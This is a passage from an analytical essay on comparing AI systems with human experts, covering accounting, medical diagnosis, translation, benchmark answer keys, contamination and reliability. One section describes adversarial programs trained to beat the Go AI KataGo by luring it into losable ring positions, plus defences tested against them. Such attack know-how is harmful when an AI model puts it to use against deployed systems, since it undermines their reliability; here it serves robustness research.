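The meaning of the 37% is less clear. Mercor had simplified the tasks from a benchmark that its experts designed to make AI models fail. The experts had made the tasks harder by adding realistic details that are easy to miss and by making later numbers depend on earlier ones, so one oversight could make most of a table wrong. If a result depends on ten earlier steps and an accountant gets each one right 90% of the time, the result is right only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). An accountant who scored 37% may therefore have done most of the steps correctly.

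The task writers had expected low scores, about 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-career one. One of them told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". When a benchmark's makers keep making it harder for models, it can also become harder for people, which lowers the human score even if accountants are as skilled as before.

The accountants also worked without colleagues or any history with the company. The model didn't have these either, so the conditions were equal in a narrow sense. But an accountant who has closed the same books for two years knows which supplier always bills late and whom to ask about an odd payment. Accountants normally rely on this knowledge, and, as Barton acknowledges, the task is harder for anyone without it. A firm could also give a model notes from previous months, but a model that already scores 100% can't score higher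 on this test.

Barton puts the model's cost at $0.21 for each item on the marking list that it got right, compared with $10.35 for the accountants, a ratio of 49. Part of this gap comes from accuracy, because the accountants got 37% of the items right and the model got 100%. Adjusting for that leaves a ratio of roughly 18, which comes from time and wages. That is still a large saving, although a firm would probably also pay someone to check the table.

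The study included only twelve people. It gives good evidence that Claude Opus 5 beats a typical accountant at this kind of task under these conditions, but weaker evidence about how it compares with the best accountants.

Mercor, which recruits experts and sells data to companies that develop AI, has a commercial interest in the subject. Barton's article argues that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and companies that agree might well hire Mercor to build them. But most of the reasons to doubt the headline come from the article itself, which also says that the results don't make accountants replaceable. A repeat by someone without a commercial interest, using accountants who already know the company's books, would settle more than another round of the same test.

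### Should the conditions be equal?

*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, makes the best-known argument for testing people and machines under equal conditions. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they show on a particular occasion. A person who knows a phone number by heart may still misdial it with cold fingers. Firestone argued that researchers comparing people with machines often see a difference in performance and assume a difference in competence.

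Firestone was mainly concerned with machines that seemed to fail in strange ways. An image classifier with a fixed list of labels might call a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus. A person would say that the pattern only looks a bit like one, but the classifier cannot give that answer. To make the comparison fair, a tester could give people the same list of labels. Testers can also place human limits on the machine, such as blurring the edges of a picture as human vision does, or give people and machines different but equally suitable versions of a task.

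The same reasoning applies when people lose, since their scores may understate their ability. On V\*, people who couldn't make out a tiny detail on a small screen might have answered correctly if they had seen it clearly. An accountant who overlooks a number in the third hour may still understand the rule that applies to it. References raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, so working without them probably explains some of the physicians' errors. But the physicians still missed almost two-thirds of the cases with references, so looking things up was not their only difficulty.

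An obvious reply is that a machine's speed, memory and freedom from fatigue are real advantages. Barton compares AI to cars, which are useful because they go faster than anyone can run. Testing a car at running speed would not show how useful it is. Similarly, a company that needs its books closed by Friday has no reason to care whether its accountants missed a number because they lacked knowledge or were tired. Slowing the model down to match them would hide the advantage the company is paying for.

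I think this reply is right about usefulness, but it applies to people's advantages too. Physicians normally have textbooks and colleagues, and accountants know their clients. A tester who lets the model use its huge memory because it normally does should let the physician use textbooks for the same reason. The 2025 diagnosis study didn't, so its 20% figure is a poor guide to what patients get from a physician.

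The usefulness of an advantage also depends on the job. Getting a diagnosis in one minute instead of twelve makes little difference to a patient who has to wait two days for a biopsy result, but it could matter a lot in a crowded emergency department.

The right test conditions depend on what the tester wants to know. Equal conditions suit questions about ability, such as whether a model can reason about pictures better than people can. Both sides need the same questions and answer options, and the tester has to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability, such as a screen that is too small. Sometimes the best way to find the cause of a gap is to relax a limit. For example, Mercor could give its accountants a second day and a checklist. If their mistakes disappeared, a lack of time and attention would explain most of the original gap. If the mistakes remained, the accountants probably lacked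 some of the knowledge.

A test to help decide whether a person or a machine should do a job is best run under ordinary working conditions. In a medical test, for example, physicians should have their usual references, records and colleagues, and the model should have the tools and supervision it would have in use. These conditions will be unequal, and the comparison should include what each side costs.

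Microsoft has planned a study of this second kind with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. Testing whether physicians do better when they use such a system requires a different experiment.

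## Answer keys, raters and scoring rules

People wrote the answer keys for many benchmarks, but a system can still match a key better than people do, even when both take the test under the same conditions. One reason is that a key often combines several people's answers, so a system can come closer to it than a typical individual does. Another is that keys contain mistakes.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with two options each, and the key is wrong on 60 of them. A person who always gives the true answer loses those 60 points and scores 94.0%. A model gets 98% of the 940 sound questions right, and on half of the other 60 it picks the same wrong answer as the key. It scores

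$$\frac{0.98 \times 940 + 0.5 \times 60}{1000} = \frac{921.2 + 30}{1000} \approx 95.1\%$$

The leaderboard would put the model 1.1 points above the person, although the person made no mistakes and the model made about 49.

The model could do this by luck, since guessing between two options matches a wrong key half the time. It needs to match only 19 of the 60 to outscore the person. It might match many more if it had learned the habits of the people who wrote the key by training on their labels. If it matched 50, its score would rise to 97.1% while its true accuracy fell to 93.1%.

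In September 2026 the company OpenEvidence reported the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). A model would have to give 60 false answers to score 100% on MedQA, so OpenEvidence's model must have matched the answer key even where it is wrong or out of date.

Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. Epoch AI had to correct 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and XLANG had to repair faulty checks in OSWorld. But the share of wrong keys limits how much they can distort a comparison. If 6% of the keys are wrong, a person's score can be at most 6 points below their true accuracy and a model's at most 6 points above its own, so the gap between them can shift by at most 12 points. Errors on that scale could easily explain a narrow lead near the top of a leaderboard,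 but not Microsoft's 47-point lead over physicians, unless a very large share of the published diagnoses were wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without the truth

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, by Xu, Walder and Xu, gives a way to compare people with a model when nobody knows the true answers. It uses how often annotators agree with one another to set an upper limit on their accuracy. Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. Then both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 81% of the items ($0.9 \times 0.9$). So if two equally accurate annotators agree on only 81% of the items, under the same assumption, their accuracy can't be higher than 90%.

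For $K$ annotators, let $\ell_i$ be the label that annotator $i$ gives to an item. The average accuracy of the annotators is at most

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

which is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs. The sum also pairs each annotator with themselves, and that counts as perfect agreement. With few annotators this makes the ceiling too generous: five people who agree with each other 81% of the time get a ceiling of 92.1%. Leaving out the self-pairs gives 90%, which is tighter but only approximate.

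The lower bound on the model's accuracy, $L$, is how often the model matches the annotators' combined label, which is the ordinary benchmark score. If $L$ is greater than $U$, the upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The ceiling requires that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. That is normally plausible, because easy items are easy for everyone. Shared mistakes don't make the ceiling too low, because they raise it by increasing agreement. The floor requires that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat that particular mistake.

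The model in the opening example only just meets the second assumption. It repeats exactly half of the wrong labels, so its score of 95.1% equals its true accuracy. If it repeated 50 of the 60 wrong labels, the assumption would fail and its score would be 4 points too high. The method wouldn't certify the model in either case, because people who always gave the true answer would agree with one another every time, which would put the human ceiling at 100%.

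Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten online workers named the most common colour or the most common shape, and the researchers knew the true answers because a program had generated the pictures. Workers were right about the shape 54.2% of the time overall, and 58.6% of the time when another worker was right. The weaker of two shape-counting models gave the true answer on 57.9% of the pictures that people had mislabelled. Both assumptions held, but a model has little chance to learn people's habitual mistakes from a counting task with computer-generated labels, and the chance is much greater when it learns from thousands of human judgements about language. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers wherever possible to check the assumptions.

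They then applied the method to published results on two collections of English text. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. SST contains passages from film reviews, labelled by how positive or negative they are, using either two or five categories.

| Benchmark | Annotators per item | Human ceiling (approximate version) | Best model's floor | Confidence that the model is better |
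|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5 | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| SST, two categories | 3 | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| SST, five categories | 3 | 66.0% | 59.1% | none |

The confidence figures are minimum probabilities, and they hold only if the assumptions do. The figure for two-category SST is low because that test has 1,821 items, compared with 10,000 in SNLI. On five-category SST, the model could still be better than people. Annotators disagree so much that their accuracy can't be above about 66%, but it could be well below that, and the model's accuracy could be well above 59.1%.

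By this method, a model from about 2020 was very probably better than the average annotator on SNLI, though any average of annotators is a low standard. The method also works only when answers either match or don't. Two excellent translations of a paragraph may have few phrases in common, so comparing translators requires a different method.

### Sentences or whole articles

Researchers usually assess a translation by comparing it with a reference translation written by a person, or by asking people to rate it. Microsoft used ratings to support its March 2018 announcement that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations.

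In a test of Microsoft's Chinese-to-English translation systems, bilingual online workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, using a slider from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, new translations that Microsoft had ordered from a translation company averaged 68.5, and the official reference translation averaged 62.1. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, had used that reference as its answer key the year before, so a system that reproduced the key word for word would have scored about seven points below Microsoft's best system.

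A tester can meet this definition of parity simply by collecting too few ratings to detect a difference. Microsoft collected a lot, at least 1,827 for each set of translations in its main comparison, but they came from three rounds of rating the same sample of sentences. When workers rated three other samples, the translation company scored higher than Microsoft's systems each time, though the difference was never statistically significant. Microsoft didn't pool these samples, so we can't tell whether the small human lead would have become significant with more data.

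Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected a different problem, that people can't see some errors in a single sentence. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience to compare the translation company's work with the output of Microsoft's best system. The translators saw the two versions side by side and picked the better one or called a tie. Four of them could see the Chinese and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and judged which version was better written. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

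| What the translators judged | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning | article | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of the English | sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of the English | article | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row is the closest to Microsoft's test and the only one without a significant difference. Professionals who judged the meaning of isolated sentences couldn't tell human from machine translation any better than the online workers had, so hiring experts wasn't enough to change the result. The professionals' ratings did differ significantly when they saw the whole article or when they were asked about the English instead of the meaning.

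For example, in one article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately and gave the app three names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of those sentences can't tell that the name changes.

The evidence is thinner than it looks in the table. Läubli and colleagues had to discard half of the translators' sentence ratings because the translators who gave them had also seen the sentences in full articles. That leaves two people in the first row and four in the second. For the two people who appear in both rows, the preference for the human version rose from 41% to 49% and the preference for the machine fell from 50% to 36%. This is the same pattern, but it rests on only 100 ratings of articles. Any two translators also agreed only about half the time.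 They probably had different ideas of what makes a translation better, since they caught nearly all of the scrambled translations that the researchers had planted and so weren't careless.

Both studies could be right about what they measured. In 2018 the system was about as good as a professional at conveying the meaning of a single sentence, but worse at translating a whole article, which is what people need when they want to read the news.

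Machines have since caught up on whole texts too. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators judged translations of multi-paragraph documents, many of them selected for difficulty. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. The main objection to Microsoft's claim doesn't apply to this test, and more capable models have come out since. But the 2018 claim was about a much weaker system, so these results don't make it correct.

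The human side of the comparison again depends on whom the organisers hired. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at earlier WMT campaigns in which experts had marked errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations. The reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of a reference's segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. (Many of these errors must be minor, since the English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86% of its segments and still ranked first.)

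Automatic scoring rewards a translation for resembling the reference, so references worse than the systems are a serious problem. Kim and colleagues deliberately put wrong names into good references, for example by crediting Pablo Picasso with another artist's painting. None of the automatic measures they tested handled this reliably, and in rankings of nine systems, the wrong names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs. Automatic scores were also misleading at WMT25. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues found that human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

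People may still translate specialised texts better than models do. A 2026 competition in translating scientific English into Turkish tested whether systems used the technical terms that experts prefer. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models were still well behind human experts at this. The gap may have narrowed since, because the strongest general-purpose model that the organisers used for comparison, GPT-5.2, is now about a year old. A good average rating on news and fiction is weak evidence of whether a system would suit a journal that needs the right term every time.

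### Do long lists win?

Scoring rules can also favour one style of answer. In medicine, this objection concerns *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which compared OpenAI's o1 series with physicians in six experiments. The paper's first version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), made a bolder claim of "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The journal version says that the model outperformed physicians.

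The best-known experiment used the records of 76 real patients who were admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston through its emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced internal medicine specialists read the records as they stood at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other physicians had already worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the complete record, including follow-up visits. They scored every list from 0 to 5, with 4 or 5 meaning that the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, was somewhere on the list.

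| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, while the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the first physician had shrunk to two patients. Two physicians are a very small sample, and their totals differed by up to seven patients.

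To keep the scorers from knowing which lists came from o1, the researchers used software to put every list into the same format, for instance by spelling out abbreviations. A physician compared 100 of the reformatted lists with the originals and found one error. The researchers then asked the scorers to guess the source of each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of them and the other for 94.4%.

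The blinding was good but not perfect. The first scorer guessed correctly for 15.2% of the lists. If both of that scorer's percentages refer to all the lists, only about 1% were guessed wrongly, so the scorer was almost always right when they guessed. Bias on those lists could have added a little to o1's lead, but it's unlikely to explain a gap of 12 to 17 points. The first scorer would have had to change the result for most of the recognised lists, and the second scorer, who almost never guessed, also had to agree on the final scores.

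Blinding can't correct for a scoring rule that favours long answers. The blogger allenlimd argues that the study had this problem, both in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* and in a letter to *Science*. The criticism is mainly about an experiment with five written cases on how to manage a patient. The earlier model o1-preview scored a median of 89% on these cases, and physicians with their usual resources scored 34%.

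Physicians grade such cases with a rubric, a list of points to award for an open-ended answer. The rubric for one question, about a patient who was losing weight, had 22 items worth 19 points in total, with no deduction for ordering unnecessary tests. A physician who names the six most useful tests may therefore get six points, while a model that names as many tests as it can gets most of the 19. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The graders still had to rate the plan "helpful", one step below full marks.

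If long lists explained the results, the model's lead should shrink when length stops paying. Several of the other experiments give some idea of whether it does:

- **First guesses.** On 101 published cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct 66.3% of the time, and one of its first ten was correct 81.2% of the time. Being allowed a list was therefore worth 15 points. But o1-preview also beat the physicians when only the first diagnosis counted.
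- **Short lists.** In six older cases, answers were limited to three diagnoses and three next steps. The model's median was 97% and the physicians' was 74%. The estimated difference was 20 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 41.
- **Dangerous diagnoses.** Graders counted how many of the diagnoses that a physician must not miss were on each list. Here o1-preview had no significant lead over physicians.
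- **Probabilities.** Participants estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result, so there was nothing to list. The model did about as well as the older GPT-4, and its estimates varied less than the clinicians' did.

allenlimd counts the last three as support for the objection, because the model's advantage was small or absent. The short-list result doesn't fit that description. A 20-point lead that narrowly misses statistical significance is what one would expect from a real advantage measured on six cases, and it occurred under a limit on length. The result on dangerous diagnoses points the other way too. A longer list can only help there, so if length were the model's main strength, it should have won easily.

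GPT-4's results are also hard to explain by length alone. It scored 42% on the five management cases with the same rubric, less than half of o1-preview's score. Either o1-preview wrote far longer answers than GPT-4 or it was much better at deciding what to do. Counting the tests in each answer would help show which.

The objection probably accounts for some of the 55-point gap on the management cases. The comparison is also weaker because the physicians' scores came from an earlier study with different graders. Most of the experiments have this weakness, but in the emergency department one, the same two people scored everyone.

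The limit of five diagnoses also makes the emergency department result harder to dismiss, although a physician who listed two still had fewer chances to be right than a model that listed five. If o1 gained mainly from covering more possibilities, its lead would be largest at triage, when the range of possible diagnoses is widest. But the lead may also have shrunk by admission because the records then included the treating doctors' assessment and plan, which both o1 and the physicians could use.

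*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, a study at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, compared five models with 15 junior emergency physicians on 154 real patients. It scored the main diagnosis separately from the breadth of the list, so a long list could not raise a model's score on the main diagnosis. On that measure, DeepSeek-V3 was right 90.0% of the time, ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 each 86.0%, and the physicians 77.5%. Junior physicians are a weaker comparison group than the specialists in Boston.

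Whether a scoring rule should reward long lists depends on what the list is for. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that such systems could be useful as a second opinion, particularly when a clinician needs to consider more possibilities. For that purpose, a fourth or fifth diagnosis that the physician hadn't thought of belongs on the list. But if the list contains 30 tests, somebody has to pay for them and the patient has to undergo them, so a rubric for test orders should deduct points for each unnecessary test.

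## Shortcuts, leaked answers and uneven reliability

A score is an average over the questions on a test, but people will use the system on other questions. Even if the answer key is correct, the average can be misleading if the system relied on a quirk of the test, had seen the answers before, or does badly on a kind of question that the test rarely includes.

### Answering without reading the question

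A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. The best-known examples come from SNLI, the sentence-pair benchmark on which a model from about 2020 very probably beat the average annotator. The first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis.

In 2018 two research groups trained simple models that saw only the hypothesis. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both, so with three possible labels these models should have been right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues got 67% in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Poliak and colleagues got 69% in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and found the same problem in several other datasets.

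The clues came from the online workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to say that nobody is there or that the people are sleeping, so words like "nobody" and "sleeping" often revealed the answer. When Gururangan and colleagues kept only the pairs that their simple model got wrong, the score of the best full model they tested fell from about 86% to 73%. That model could still do much of the task without relying on these clues, but its headline score was too high.

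McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for a different shortcut in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary datasets, a second sentence that reuses the first one's words usually follows from it. Their test included many pairs for which this isn't true. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor". BERT, a leading language model at the time, did well on the ordinary test but was right far less than half the time on these pairs. After the researchers added similar examples to the training data, the models avoided most of these mistakes.

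Developers of current models rarely train them on a single collection like this, but a model can still pass a weak test with incomplete work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public programming tasks. The model changes a program's code, and hidden tests check the result. On some tasks, those tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an unfinished solution could pass. AI agents helping with the audit found this problem in 4.1% of the tasks, while experienced engineers found it in 9.4%. The audit didn't count how many unfinished solutions had actually passed, so these percentages are closer to an upper limit on how much scores were inflated than an estimate of it.

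### Questions the system has seen before

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a system's training data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021) measured a simple form of it in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. In three benchmarks of factual questions, about 30% of the test questions were near-copies of questions in the training set. BART, a language model that had to answer from memory, gave the exact expected answer to 67% to 72% of the repeated questions, depending on the benchmark. When neither the question nor its answer had appeared in training, it scored below 2%.

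BART had mostly learned particular answers, which would be of little use to someone with a new question. Repeated questions may also be easier, since people ask more often about famous things, but that could hardly explain why BART's score fell to almost zero. The scores of systems that could look up the answer in Wikipedia fell much less.

Contamination is harder to measure in today's models because their training data includes a large part of the public internet. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and the original fixes are public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

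OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to look for leaked answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly after seeing a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word from memory, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. Reproducing a fix when questioned doesn't prove that a model used it during the test, but OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen.

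Faulty tests made such memories more useful. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. Many of the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. A model that had never seen the fixes would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

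GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which are worth 6 points on the benchmark. The tests for one of these problems required an option called "edit_only". GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that this option was added in about version 4.1 of the software, a detail that could have come from the release notes. A programmer working on the problem before that release couldn't have read those notes.

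OpenAI didn't say how many points each model gained from memory, so nobody can subtract them from the old scores. Models may well have become better at programming over the same period, but the last few points on this benchmark can't show that. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. The engineers' labels suggest that about a quarter of all tasks could reject a correct solution. The best model must have passed some of those through memory, luck or a good guess at what the original programmers had done. Newer coding tests are meant to avoid these problems, partly by using new tasks written by people.

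### A Go champion's blind spot

A system can also be far better than people on average and still fail badly in one kind of situation. The clearest example is KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go much better than the best human players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this method with a simple rule and trained another attacker.

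The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture, much later than a human player would.

KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and its strength depends on how many search steps it takes. With 4,096 steps per move, it is much stronger than any person, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million steps, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs can beat the attacker, though, because it plays ordinary Go badly.

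People can also copy the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after more training it won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against new attackers. Here are the results when the defended program took 65,536 search steps per move:

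| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| More practice on ring positions (KataGo in May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one attacker trained with little compute won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. But each defence worked much better against attacks the program had already faced than against new ones. One new attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Later versions of KataGo may be more robust, but in 2024 a known weakness remained after more than a year of attempts to fix it.

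This weakness barely affects KataGo's average results. If a dangerous ring appeared in one of every 10,000 ordinary games and KataGo lost all of those, its win rate would fall by 0.01 percentage points. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. An amateur who wants to study a game can ignore the weakness. But an opponent who knows about it can set up the ring in most games, so a similar weakness in a fraud detector could be very expensive.

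### Sixteen correct answers

Systems can also give different answers to the same question. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures how consistently models get easy questions right. It has 544 questions about text and pictures, arranged in 136 families of four (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question involves counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

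The researchers looked at social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models to find out which basic skills the questions should cover. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models from spring 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. Each of these questions and three variations on it form a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

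OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first of the 18 models, getting 97.8% of single attempts right and passing 92.4% of the families. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The top five models each solved every family at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

If Astra's mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, it would pass only about 70% of the families ($0.978^{16}$). It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families. Astra is more reliable than its average suggests on most kinds of easy question, but it often goes wrong on a few. Knowing which few would help a user more than knowing its average score or the share of families it passed.

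Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. Text-only questions make up 42% of the exam but account for at most 27% of the mistakes. This is mild evidence that rewording an easy text question rarely confuses current models, unlike the language models of 2019. But the models couldn't use code or other tools, and some might read pictures better if they could crop and enlarge them.

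The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers looked for questions that models got wrong. Astra's 92.4% score doesn't mean that it will fail one in 13 simple requests.

### Small errors in long tasks

Occasional mistakes matter more to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that one unrepaired error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 20 steps is

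$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.7% of the steps right. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions could fail most multi-step tasks for this reason. By the same arithmetic, that would take 17 steps at 96% and 35 steps at 98%.

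Real agents often do better than this, because they can check their work. Suppose the agent notices 80% of its errors and tries those steps once more, again with a 95% chance of success. Its accuracy per step becomes

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$$

and its chance of completing 20 steps rises to 79%. A programming agent can find many of its errors by running the code. An agent that writes a market report has no comparable test, so it would probably notice fewer of them.

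A second attempt also helps less when the agent has a systematic weakness. If only half of its retries succeed, its chance of completing the task is 54%. If it always repeats the same mistake, as KataGo did with the rings, checking won't help unless the agent can try a different method or ask someone.

The assumption of independent errors can also make the estimate too low. If an agent never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 90% of the steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but without any checking it completes 56% of the tasks instead of 36%. Claude Opus 5, for example, got through the long calculations of the month-end closes without an error. Testers therefore have to run the long tasks, because a 95% score on short questions isn't enough to predict how an agent will do on them.

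### People make mistakes too

People also skim questions, remember old exam answers and have bad days. The accountants in Mercor's study missed most of the items, and hurried online workers probably skimmed some of the passages in language benchmarks. A company that rejects a system for failing 2% of the time may employ people who fail more often.

Humanity's First Exam supports this reply. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions. Astra scored 97.8% on the original questions and their variations, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly and that at least one model had failed. Astra still scored 7 points higher than the raters, even though both rules favour people.

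Nobody seems to have given people the harder test, which requires 16 correct answers. If their mistakes were independent, people with 90.8% accuracy would pass only 21% of the families. They would probably do better, because some people are more careful than others and some questions are harder. But the exam gives no reason to assume that a typical person would pass 92.4% of them.

To compare the reliability of people and machines fairly, a tester would need to give both the same new questions, with several variations of each. People remember their recent answers, so they should see the variations on different days. Both should be allowed to check their work if they could do so on the job. The tester should report the results for each type of question, since the average could hide a serious weakness on either side.

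The comparison also needs many attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts in the accounting study, but a system with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same ($0.86^{20}$). An 86% success rate could be good enough for a first draft that an accountant will check, but not for payments that go out automatically.

For systems that people might attack, the tester should also pay someone to look for weak spots in both the system and the people it is compared with. Fraud works because people have weak spots too. But a person who falls for a trick once can often learn to avoid variations of it, while Tseng and colleagues found that the Go program KataGo needed separate training for ring patterns that look almost the same to a human player.

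Finally, the tester should measure how often different workers make the same mistake. If two clerks each independently miss 5% of invoice errors, only 0.25% of the errors get past both. Two copies of the same model might miss nearly the same 5%. A second system from another company may also share the first one's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues report that people also used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, four Go programs from different developers.

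## From test tasks to paid work

An office worker who files a travel claim has to find the company's rules, collect the receipts, notice that one is missing and ask about it. If a booking changes halfway through, the worker has to redo some of this. The worker is also responsible if the claim is wrong. To turn such a job into a benchmark, a designer usually writes down exactly what is wanted, supplies the right files and decides what counts as a correct result. This makes the task easy to score, but it also means the designer has already done part of the job.

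### Two-minute computer tasks

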